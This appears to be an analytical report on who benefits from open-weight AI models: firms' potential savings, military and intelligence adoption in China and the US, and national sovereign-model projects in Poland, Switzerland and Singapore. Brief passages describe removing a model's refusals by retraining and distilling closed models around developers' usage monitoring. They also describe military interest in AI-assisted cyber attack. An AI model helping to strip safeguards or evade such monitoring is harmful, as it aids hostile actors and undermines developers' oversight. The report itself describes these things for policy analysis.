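In 2025 most firms had not switched to open models, which is surprising if those models are cheaper and give more control. Nagle and Yue (2025) examined this in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, using the daily token count and price of every model on the marketplace OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Many of OpenRouter's customers are companies or makers of AI applications, but the platform handled just under 1 per cent of the market for this kind of service.

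Nagle and Yue then matched each model to its scores on public benchmarks. Weighted by use, open models cost about 16 per cent as much per token as closed ones. They averaged about 90 per cent of the closed models' score on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. Yet open models processed only about 21 per cent of tokens and earned about 4 per cent of revenue. In the week of 14 September, customers spent about $2.7 million on models from Anthropic and $76,000 on models from DeepSeek, the highest-earning open developer.

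Nagle and Yue attribute the low prices mainly to competition among hosts. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Open developers were also catching up faster. An open model took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed model's score on GPQA in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

To estimate what customers could have saved, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that were "dominated", meaning that an open model scored higher and cost less. They then recalculated spending as if everyone using a dominated model had switched to a better open one. On OpenRouter alone, customers would have saved between $104 million and $146 million in 2025, or 57 to 80 per cent of what they spent. Applied to the whole market, which the investment firm Menlo Ventures put at $35.1 billion, the method gives a saving of $24.8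 billion. Across the three estimates of market size that Nagle and Yue used, including Menlo's, the saving ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

Nagle and Yue also ran the calculation in reverse, as if existing users of open models had switched to closed ones. They estimated that these users were already gaining between $350 million and $1.23 billion across the market. By these estimates, companies in 2025 were missing out on at least 16 times as much as they had gained. This weakens the claim that companies were already benefiting greatly from open models, although it strengthens the claim that they could.

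The $24.8 billion is probably an upper estimate of the savings that were realistically available. The calculation assumes that OpenRouter's customers resemble other customers. Nagle and Yue argue that OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, so other firms probably miss out on even more. But large firms often buy directly from the closed developers and may pay less than the advertised price. Price per token is also an imperfect guide to total cost, because some models use more tokens than others to finish the same job. In the tests by Artificial Analysis described earlier, Kimi K3 cost only about 10 per cent less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol.

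*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites Nagle and Yue and a second paper for the finding that open models cost 70 to 90 per cent less than equally capable closed ones. These two sources are not fully independent, because the second paper grew out of earlier research that also used OpenRouter's data.

Nagle and Yue suggest several reasons why customers stayed with closed models, including the cost of switching, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models. They cannot separate these reasons with their data. Two of them appear in the House inquiry, where DoorDash estimated that replacing an embedded model would take six months and Anysphere raised a concern about geopolitical risk. Customers may also have stayed because the closed models were better. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public benchmarks miss many of the most impressive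 recent improvements in closed models. If so, some of the models that Nagle and Yue counted as dominated were worth their higher price. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they compared only prices and benchmark scores, and that customers may care about other things.

The study is also more than a year old, and the reluctance it found seems to have weakened since, at least on the same platform. According to Uren, 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

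Neither figure covers models that companies run on their own servers or adapt for themselves, as Airbnb does. Surveys could fill the gap, but those who pay for them often have a stake in the answer. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025) states that Meta, which was then giving away its Llama models, commissioned a study of open AI's economic effects from the foundation's research arm. The foundation supports open-source software and is one of Nagle's employers. The $35.1 billion estimate relies on a survey by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in OpenRouter. Both surveys date from 2025, so they provide little evidence of how companies responded to later models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

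### Routine work, hosting bills and hidden users

Sceptics object that companies use open models mainly for cheap, undemanding work. Enterprise DNA similarly explains Airbnb's and Anysphere's choices by saying that a task that doesn't need the best model should go to the cheapest acceptable one. Airbnb's summaries fit this description, but Composer 2 doesn't, since it was Anysphere's flagship product, and neither does the investigation at Hugging Face. Still, a good deal of corporate use probably is routine, so a very large number of tasks can add up to a modest amount of money.

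By a rough calculation, an open model at a sixth of GPT-5's price would save Airbnb about $500,000 a year on its 250,000 daily summaries. This assumes that each summary requires a model to read 3,000 tokens and write 300. In November 2025, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so each summary would cost about two-thirds of a cent. The total would be about $1,700 a day, or a little over $600,000 a year. The token counts are guesses, and a cheaper closed model would reduce the saving. The saving is small for a company of Airbnb's size, which may be why it also stressed flexibility to the committees.

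The same example helps answer a second objection, that running an open model can cost more than paying for a closed one. Renting eight H100 chips at $2 an hour each costs $384 a day. If those chips can handle Airbnb's 250,000 summaries a day with a mid-sized model, renting them is much cheaper than using GPT-5. GPT-5 would be cheaper for a firm with fewer than about 57,000 summaries a day, even before counting the cost of staff to maintain the server. At Airbnb's volume, a hosting company that charged by the token at a sixth of GPT-5's price would cost about $280 a day, less than either renting chips or using GPT-5.

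The objection therefore holds for many firms that want their own server, but not for those that pay a host for each token. Uren points out that the House committees compared prices per token, where American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones, but did not evaluate the cost of self-hosting. The Armilla essay favours open weights but concedes that closed models may suit work where running a model independently adds more complexity than value.

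A third problem is that the best-known cases may not be typical. The committees wrote to Airbnb because its chief executive had publicly praised Qwen, and they had reason to choose striking examples, since they wanted to show that American firms were becoming dependent on China. The volumes that Airbnb reported are large, but they don't show what share of its AI work Qwen does. In Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI makes a similar complaint about the wider debate on Chinese AI, saying that people often assume individual examples represent the whole field.

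Secrecy, by contrast, leads to undercounting. Outsiders know that Anysphere's Composer 2 uses a Chinese model only because a developer looked into it, and firms that quietly run Qwen on their own servers don't appear in sales figures. The committees' proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would make such use easier to count. It wouldn't help much with governments, which can have stronger reasons than Anysphere to keep their use secret. The committees found Chinese military tenders for some of the same model families that American companies use, including a tender for an air-gapped network.

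## The case that militaries and security services gain the most

Militaries and intelligence services do much of their most sensitive work on air-gapped networks, which are not connected to the internet. They can't use a closed model there in the ordinary way, because each request has to travel to the owner's computers. With an open-weight model, a technician can download the files on an ordinary machine, check them, carry them into the secure building on a disk and load them onto servers there, where the model runs without needing anything more from its maker.

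The maker of a downloadable model can't turn a foreign army away, monitor its requests or limit what it does with the model. The maker can write rules into the licence, but it has no practical way to enforce them against a foreign army, and engineers who hold the weights can train away the refusals. Banks and hospitals value privacy too, but a contract with a supplier usually gives them enough of it. An intelligence service that wants to search intercepted messages may have no supplier it trusts to see them. A downloaded model gives such a service an ability it could not otherwise have, however few requests it sends.

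Most of the public evidence comes from China, whose military advertises many of its purchases.

### A Chinese military model built on Llama

In June 2024, researchers from two civilian universities and two institutes of the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science described how they had adapted Meta's Llama for intelligence work. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, reports that they started with a 13-billion-parameter version. They specialised it in open-source intelligence, the analysis of news, social media and other public material. Their model, ChatBIT, would need only about 6.5 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so a good laptop could run it. Meta's terms prohibited military use and espionage, but Meta could not disable the researchers' copy.

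ChatBIT fits the argument well, since a Chinese military institute could hardly have bought the same thing from Meta. But the evidence is a single paper, which shows that people working for the Chinese military had the weights and trained them further, but not whether any unit used the resulting model. The researchers said their model could help with intelligence analysis, planning, training and command decisions. They also warned that existing language models invented facts too often for direct use in open-source intelligence. Haver cautions that organisations that build or sell such tools have a reason to exaggerate how well the tools work.

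After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Chinese military units could get strong model weights from a domestic company. Haver judged it very likely that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, adopted DeepSeek's models quickly. On the PLA's intelligence work, Haver relied on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied it with a DeepSeek-based model.

### How many requests name an open-weight model

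The largest collection of PLA purchase requests comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from January 2023 to December 2024. The PLA published them to attract bids, especially from companies that had never worked for it.

The 9,000 requests cover drones, virtual reality, data storage and robotics as well as language models, so the figure is not a count of open-weight models in military hands. The collection also ends a month before R1 appeared. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by technique, because many notices contain too little detail. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers could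 not tell whether the requests had led to working systems. Outsiders can't easily check the quotations, because the notices are no longer online and the researchers withhold references to them.

Counts of requests that name particular models are much smaller. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating the use of DeepSeek and one referring to Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly asked for DeepSeek-based tools. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published their study, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

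Cheung and Lau add that the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months. Even a hundred DeepSeek documents would be only one in 45,000 of those. Most of the other notices presumably concern things like food, building work and spare parts, so the small share doesn't mean that DeepSeek is unimportant to the PLA. It also makes little sense to compare a few dozen tenders with the 330,000 conversations and summaries that Airbnb's Qwen models handle each day, since a single tender might lead to a system that thousands of people use or to nothing.

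*China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) describes five more notices from the House committees' report of November 2026. The committees were looking for mentions of Chinese models in military documents, so the notices show what kinds of work the PLA had in mind but not how common such requests are.

These collections also overlap, so adding up the documents in different studies could count some projects twice. Reuters saw the Jamestown study before publication and drew on it. In one of the five House notices, dated 10 July and concerning a cyber range (a training environment where personnel practise on computer systems), the military asked for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, quote the same two phrases from a notice that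 a unit in Anhui Province published in March 2025, also for a cyber range with DeepSeek. The later notice may be a second attempt at the same purchase, or its author may have copied the specification, but nobody has established a link.

### What the Chinese military wants the models for

The notice that best fits the core argument is a PLA request for comments from May 2026. The PLA required DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from the Shanghai company MiniMax to work entirely on an internal military network without internet access. It wanted to use them to write software and build agents, which are systems that carry out tasks. By asking for four model families, the PLA could also avoid depending on any one of them, much as companies choose open weights so they can switch models.

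IANS describes two other requests that involve adapting or building on the models as well as running them. In October 2024 the PLA asked for GLM models from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, on a military office network where staff could adapt them for local use. A January 2026 notice was for command-system servers on which developers could work with Qwen as well as DeepSeek. A buyer can plan such work around a model's published files before choosing a contractor, which is harder with a closed model.

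Some of the requested uses are barely military. In a notice of 2 July, the PLA asked for a system that runs DeepSeek or Qwen locally to help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions. A civilian hospital with confidential patient data might ask for the same system. It could save doctors time, but it would give China little advantage in a war.

McFaul and Bresnick found requests closer to combat. In August 2025 a unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to translate, write documents, compare images and analyze flight paths. Another request was for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third was for DeepSeek to work with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

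In one request, from May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of fast memory in total. Running a 70-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter takes only about 140 GB, but fine-tuning all of it takes about 1,120 GB by the rule of 16 bytes per parameter. The laboratory therefore probably meant to train the models further or run many copies. "DeepSeek-70B" is presumably Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama after DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs, so American weights may have reached the laboratory through a Chinese company.

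The models in that request were free to download, but the H100s were under American export controls. McFaul and Bresnick counted hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They could not estimate how many such chips the PLA uses, and many other notices they collected require domestic technology.

Open weights may matter most in cyber operations, where a military has strong reasons to hide its work and closed models often refuse to help. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China write that an American developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September 2026 and found it could build complete attacks on software by itself, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A hostile intelligence service with no prospect of being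 approved to use Mythos could download Zhipu's model the day it came out.

### From tender to use

A public tender shows that someone in the military wanted a product, but not that a contractor delivered it, that it worked or that soldiers used it. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records in 2025. HotNews.ro's *Câini roboți și roiuri de drone cu inteligență artificială*, a Romanian version of the Reuters story, notes that the agency could not establish whether all the products existed, and that a patent need not describe working technology.

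Some evidence comes closer to actual use. In February 2025, according to the same story, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can provide combat support on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Communist Party officials promoted it as an early example of what DeepSeek could do for the military, so the launch was partly publicity. Cheung and Lau also cite a senior aircraft designer in Shenyang, who worked on two of China's fighter jets and said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. His account is first-hand, but it describes use in an engineering office rather than in the field.

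Contract awards are stronger evidence than tenders, because the buyer has at least chosen a supplier. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose computers use Huawei's chips. But QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the PLA banned 100 Trust from bidding for a year because it had submitted falsified materials. The falsified bid may have had nothing to do with DeepSeek, but the ban shows that a company can win PLA contracts and still be an unreliable supplier.

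Some Chinese military researchers have doubts about the models themselves. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. They found V3 sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other researchers criticised tests with samples too small to support firm conclusions.

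The more enthusiastic papers also contain claims that are hard to believe. One paper put DeepSeek at about an eighth of GPT-4's size and concluded that it could run on drones, though OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have 671 billion parameters each. Even at 4 bits per parameter, each model would need about 335 GB, far more than a small drone's computer can hold. The claim makes sense only for the much smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

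Militaries also need data that doesn't come with a downloaded model. According to CSET researchers cited in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the PLA has limited combat experience and lacks many of the datasets it would need, such as classified images of military equipment and the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons. A military can use a downloaded language model to translate foreign news reports immediately, but it needs recordings of an unfamiliar radar's signals before a model can recognise that radar.

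### The Pentagon looks for suppliers that cannot walk away

On 1 May 2026, the American defence department announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX to put their AI on its classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the approval covered both networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems. Two of the firms, Nvidia and Reflection, brought open weights into the programme. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, and Reflection is a start-up, backed by Nvidia and others, that builds open-weight models.

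Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described open source as a new effort for the department. He said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that one partner had not wanted to work with the department on its terms. He was evidently referring to Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Maven, the contractor Palantir's military data system, when the two sides fell out. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused to accept any restrictions.

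The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Whatever the final outcome, the government's reasoning favours open weights. Nvidia could object to what the military does with Nemotron, but it couldn't change or withdraw the copies on the military's own servers.

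The announcement is weak evidence that the models are being used. Some of the eight firms were still finalising details in May, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it was paying. Two contractors provide slightly more evidence. EdgeRunner AI, a start-up that builds assistants for soldiers, fine-tuned the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models on military documents in 2025. It reported that the resulting model matched GPT-5 on most of its own military tests. Palantir offers Nemotron for air-gapped systems. Both contractors could adapt already trained weights without sending military material to the developer.

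The Pentagon may have to give up some performance for independence, since the best American open-weight models trail the leading Chinese ones. It is unlikely to put DeepSeek on its secret networks, so it has to choose between weaker open models from American companies and stronger closed ones whose owners may set conditions. The PLA doesn't face this choice, because the strongest open-weight models come from China.

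### The CSIS argument about maintenance

Before the dispute with Anthropic, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued that open models would help defence buyers. Its late-2024 paper, *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, is mainly about what happens after the military has bought a system.

Militaries use equipment for decades, and an AI system needs retraining as conditions change. If a contractor builds the system on a closed model, only the model's owner can alter the weights, so the owner can charge what it likes for retraining or decline to do it. If the system uses an open-weight model, the military can ask several firms to bid for the work. CSIS compares this to helicopter maintenance. In a programme worth nearly $70 billion, the US Army turned down a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winner's because the bidder hadn't met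 its requirements for access to technical data. The Army accepted a higher initial price so that other firms could repair the aircraft later.

CSIS adds that open models help the military even when it buys a closed one, because having an alternative lets it bargain harder. Open models also simplify security checks. The military might have to clear both the contractor and the model's owner to change a closed model inside a secret system, but only the contractor if the model's weights are open. Open developers also work on unglamorous problems that matter to intelligence analysts, such as searching large collections of documents by meaning.

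The argument's main weakness is that CSIS had no figures for how much the military would save. It called its evidence preliminary and asked for a study of costs. A military also has to pay staff to keep an open model running, which the supplier of a closed model does for its customers. The comparison with helicopters is imperfect too. An army can't easily replace its helicopters after two years, but it may well want to replace a language model by then, and a maintenance contract is worth less if the product is soon obsolete. The argument is strongest for models inside weapons and vehicles, which change slowly and which the military has to test thoroughly after each alteration.

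### Small models on drones

Open weights have probably had their most direct effect on combat through models far smaller than Kimi K3. In Ukraine, drone makers take openly available vision models, which find objects in images, and retrain them on footage from the front. The models run on a cheap computer aboard the drone, so it can keep following its target when jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. A closed model on a distant server would be useless then, because the drone couldn't reach it.

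Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology have pursued the same goal. In 2024, they described shrinking an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video and support targeting decisions after losing contact, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*.

Small vision models spread the benefit more widely than large language models do, because retraining one takes a gaming graphics card and a good collection of images, which a small country or an armed group can obtain. The model is also only one part of the weapon. The Decoder cites the CSET researchers' view that the war in Ukraine has shown how different developing an autonomous drone is from using it effectively on a contested battlefield. Ukraine's advantage over other users of the same public models lies largely in its footage and in how quickly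 its engineers hear from the front.

### Closed models reach militaries too

The air gap is a weaker barrier to closed models than the core argument implies. OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed, were among the firms that signed in May 2026, and Claude was on classified networks before their models were. A closed developer can install a copy of its model on secure servers and keep control of the weights by contract. According to Breaking Defense, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos even though the administration was trying to ban the company from government work. The agency could choose any American model and apparently accepted a closed one because it was better at cyber operations.

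For the American military, open weights are mostly insurance against a supplier that refuses or overcharges. Few other militaries have the money, trusted status and domestic companies to get a frontier model installed on their own terms, so most others gain more than the American military does from a model they can download.

Keeping a model closed doesn't reliably deny it to a hostile military either. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, Reuters, 2026) describes more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents showing that military-linked researchers widely used distillation, in some cases with the outputs of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters identified about two dozen further cases.

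The clearest example comes from Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on those summaries to do the same job inside the military's networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a model that monitors social media. Anthropic told Reuters that it offers no commercial access in China and monitors for violations of its rules, but neither measure prevented this use.

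These cases weaken the claim that militaries need open weights to benefit from foreign AI, but they don't refute it. Unit 96941 used summaries from GPT-3.5 to gain one useful skill, but it did not obtain the model itself. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that distilled models remain less capable than the models they learn from. To distill GPT-3.5, the unit also needed the weights of a Chinese model that it could train and run on its own network. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were weak models by 2026. A unit starting the same project after July could have used Kimi K3 to write better summaries on its own servers, where no foreign company could see the code.

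A more serious objection is that China's military would probably have had DeepSeek and Qwen even if their makers had never published them. Both makers are Chinese companies, so the PLA could have bought private copies or pressured the companies to supply them. The House committees report that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, and their published report doesn't describe the conversations. But a military that can visit a developer in person needs a public download less than a military on the other side of the world does.

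Publication still helped the PLA. 100 Trust, an IT firm with 266 employees in China's coal belt, could offer DeepSeek-based systems without first negotiating a licence from DeepSeek. That lets more firms bid and makes experiments that last three to six months easier to arrange. The PLA gained speed and lower prices more than an ability it could not have had otherwise. Ukraine's drones come closer to such an ability, as does ChatBIT, since Meta would not have sold Llama to the Academy of Military Science.

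Military benefits also partly cancel out, because rivals can download the same files. If two rival armies use DeepSeek to translate intercepted messages, both read them faster, but neither gains much advantage over the other. Any remaining advantage goes to the army with more chips, better data or more capable engineers. Companies compete too, but when two travel firms spend less on answering customers, the firms or their customers still keep the savings.

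The strongest reply in support of this case is that outsiders see only the work militaries choose to reveal, so secret use could be far larger than the public documents suggest. The CSET collection contains no classified requests, and the House report has a classified annex. But the public record would look much the same if most of the experiments had failed, so secrecy can't count as evidence of heavy use. CSIS recommended that the Pentagon collect data on which of its systems contain open models and what they save. Publishing that data would do more to settle the question than finding more tenders.

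## The case that governments without a leading AI developer gain the most

Civilian ministries publish more about their AI projects than armies do, so their gains from open weights are easier to check. Poland, Singapore and Switzerland have no company that can match OpenAI or Moonshot, but each can download a released model, train it further on its own languages, laws and records, and run it on computers within its borders. Without such releases, they would have to rent a foreign company's service or build something much weaker themselves.

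Many governments dislike renting AI models because another state could interfere. Chatham House describes growing concern, even among American allies, about the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data that US-based companies store abroad. The US government has also blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, reports that foreign reactions centred on Washington's "kill switch" rather than the model's dangers. According to the memo, most governments pursuing AI sovereignty don't expect complete independence but want enough control to act in their own interests. A model on a domestic server can provide that control for some tasks.

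Language is another motive. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers in Wrocław tested it on 25 language tasks, including several in Polish. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's Polish was often below an acceptable standard and that it knew too little about Polish culture and history. Models built mainly for English also need more computation to process Polish text of the same length, because they split Polish words into more tokens. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model uses an average of 1.88 tokens for an English word and 3.14 for a Polish one.

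### Training, adapting or hosting

A government that wants its own model can train one from scratch, continue training a released model on new text, or host a released model unchanged. Training from scratch gives the most control over what goes into the model. Continued training adds local knowledge to a model whose initial training a foreign developer has already paid for. Hosting requires no training, and staff can still give the model local documents with each question.

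Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre trained Apertus from scratch. In the main run, described in *Apertus* (2025), they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens of text. South Korea's SK Telecom also trained its 519-billion-parameter model, A.X K1, from scratch, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Poland's PLLuM consortium instead took models from Meta and Mistral and continued training them on about 140 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the Swiss total.

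The table below gives rough computing costs, mostly at $2 per chip-hour, the 2026 rental price for an H100 cited earlier. The Polish figure is an estimate that assumes training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a common rule of thumb. The Apertus 1.5 figure comes from *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an upgrade of the Swiss models. *AlienLM* (2026), a paper about privacy, gives the price of a small fine-tuning run. The hosting example uses the memory requirement from AI Singapore's description of *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, a model for Southeast Asian languages.

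| Approach | Example | Chip-hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6 million | $12 million |
| Train from scratch | A.X K1, 519 billion parameters | 1.8–2.7 million | $3.6–5.4 million |
| Continue training one's own model | Apertus 1.5, in two sizes | 2 million | $4 million |
| Continue training a foreign model | PLLuM's version of Llama 3.1 70B | About 40,000 | About $80,000 |
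| Fine-tune a small model | A Llama model with 8 billion parameters | Under 48 | $100–150 |
| Host a finished model | SEA-LION v4.5, 27 billion parameters, on one H100 | 8,760 a year | $17,500 a year |

These figures leave out failed experiments, testing and, above all, people. Singapore set aside S$70 million (about US$54 million) for a programme that covers SEA-LION and a second national model, according to *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (2025). In Poland, a follow-up project to put PLLuM into public services cost PLN 19 million (about US$5 million) in 2025, according to OPI PIB, one of the research institutes involved. A government that starts from a model released abroad still has to pay for linguists, engineers and licensed text.

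The Polish team also tested the value of foreign weights by training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on all the text it had collected, using Mistral's design but its own way of splitting words into tokens. The model needed only 2.19 tokens per Polish word and wrote grammatical Polish, but it often invented facts and did significantly worse on the team's benchmarks than other models of its size. Kocoń and colleagues blame a shortage of text, since leading developers train on trillions of tokens and there isn't that much good Polish text. They got better results by further training public models. Foreign weights therefore give a country with a mid-sized language general knowledge that it could not easily get from its own texts, even with more money for chips.

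Computing power was not Switzerland's main obstacle either. The large Apertus model took 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Yet an engineer at Artificialy, a company that works with Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Part of the gap comes from the team's own limits on its training data. The project's co-leader, Martin Jaggi, said in an interview with the Swiss firm ti&m that the team uses only publicly available text and respects websites' requests not to collect their text.

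### Whose models governments build on

By mid-2026, CNAS was tracking 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, about 63 of which build or adapt models. Only 25 of the model projects name a base model, and Meta's Llama appears in 14 of them. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that three-fifths of the foreign base models are American, with France's Mistral and Google's Gemma tied for second behind Llama. Alibaba's Qwen appears in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

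Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index, breaks its data down further in consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. As of January 2026, 23 projects had named 36 base models between them, since some used several. Llama accounted for 14, Mistral's models for 7, Gemma for 6, Qwen for 5 and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper for 3. Qwen had appeared in only one project before 2025, but then gained one each quarter. If that pace continues, Chavez expects Chinese models to underlie about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027. American models probably keep their lead partly because many projects began when Llama was the obvious choice. The counts give a pilot the same weight as a national service, so they indicate which suppliers governments choose rather than how much people use the resulting models.

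Poorer regions rely most on adapting open models. *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, cites a separate index in which adapted open models make up nearly 80 per cent of sovereign AI activity in Africa and Central Asia. This fits the argument that releasing a model openly helps most where a government could not have trained a comparable one.

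Other governments are moving away from foreign base models. CNAS counts 21 projects that train models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024, and attributes the growth to fear of losing access to foreign providers. The 21 projects make up between a third and two-fifths of all model projects, depending on which CNAS total is used. About two-thirds of their models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and all are far behind the frontier. These projects can still borrow from open releases. The Korean A.X K1, for example, uses a memory-saving technique called multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek published in 2024 along with one of its models.

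### What the projects have produced

Singapore has changed the base model for SEA-LION more than once. *SEA-LION* describes two forms of version 3, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma. In November 2025, the national programme AI Singapore adopted Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the new version was trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, about one 360th of the amount in Qwen's original training. Alibaba provided technical support, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation.

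The Qwen-based SEA-LION ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on a test of Southeast Asian languages and could run on a laptop with 32 GB of memory, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen Powers AI Singapore Latest LLM*. Alibaba Cloud and AI Singapore both had an interest in a good result, but the small memory requirement is an advantage for a school or clinic without a server. There is less evidence about users. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said that more than 200 teams had registered for a contest to build applications with models such as SEA-LION. This suggests interest among developers but doesn't establish that any ministry or hospital relies on the model.

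Poland has made its model available to far more people. The digital ministry funded PLLuM from 2023, and six research institutions released 18 models in early 2025. On 31 December 2025 the government added a PLLuM-based assistant to mObywatel, the state's app for identity documents and public services. Standerski (2026), a deputy minister writing to parliament, said the assistant was meant to help people with official business and guide them through the app. The Polish government's *Expanding Digital Public Services Through "mObywatel"* reports that the app has more than 12 million users. The assistant could reach all of them, but far fewer may have used it.

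The consortium's prototype assistant answered questions from a checked collection of official documents. The OECD's *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026) describes the finished service as a verified alternative to general chatbots. Much of its reliability presumably comes from the documents, so a recent multilingual model might work about as well without further training in Polish. The 2022 version of ChatGPT was weak in Polish, but Qwen3 covered 119 languages even before Singapore adapted it. As foreign models improve in smaller languages, hosting one unchanged may become better value than adapting it.

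The best-documented benefit to a civilian administration is in the Swiss canton of Ticino, where staff translate confidential papers between Italian, German, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. They may use the online translator DeepL, but must remove personal details from sensitive documents by hand. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how Artificialy fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model for the canton, which runs it in its own data centre. About 100 employees were to test it first. Jaggi has since said that the canton uses it in regular work, and that the Federal Supreme Court and the city of Zurich are running pilots.

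In Artificialy's own tests, the small Apertus model scored 90 per cent on translation before fine-tuning and 94 per cent afterwards, compared with 91.4 per cent for Meta's Llama Scout. EPFL's account mentions no fine-tuned version of Scout, which might have matched or beaten Apertus. The result still shows that a small model can be good enough for a well-defined task. The canton could have kept its documents at home with a foreign model, since Artificialy's tool had previously used the French model Mixtral. But using Apertus let the canton know what data the model was trained on, which its officials considered an ethical obligation for a public body.

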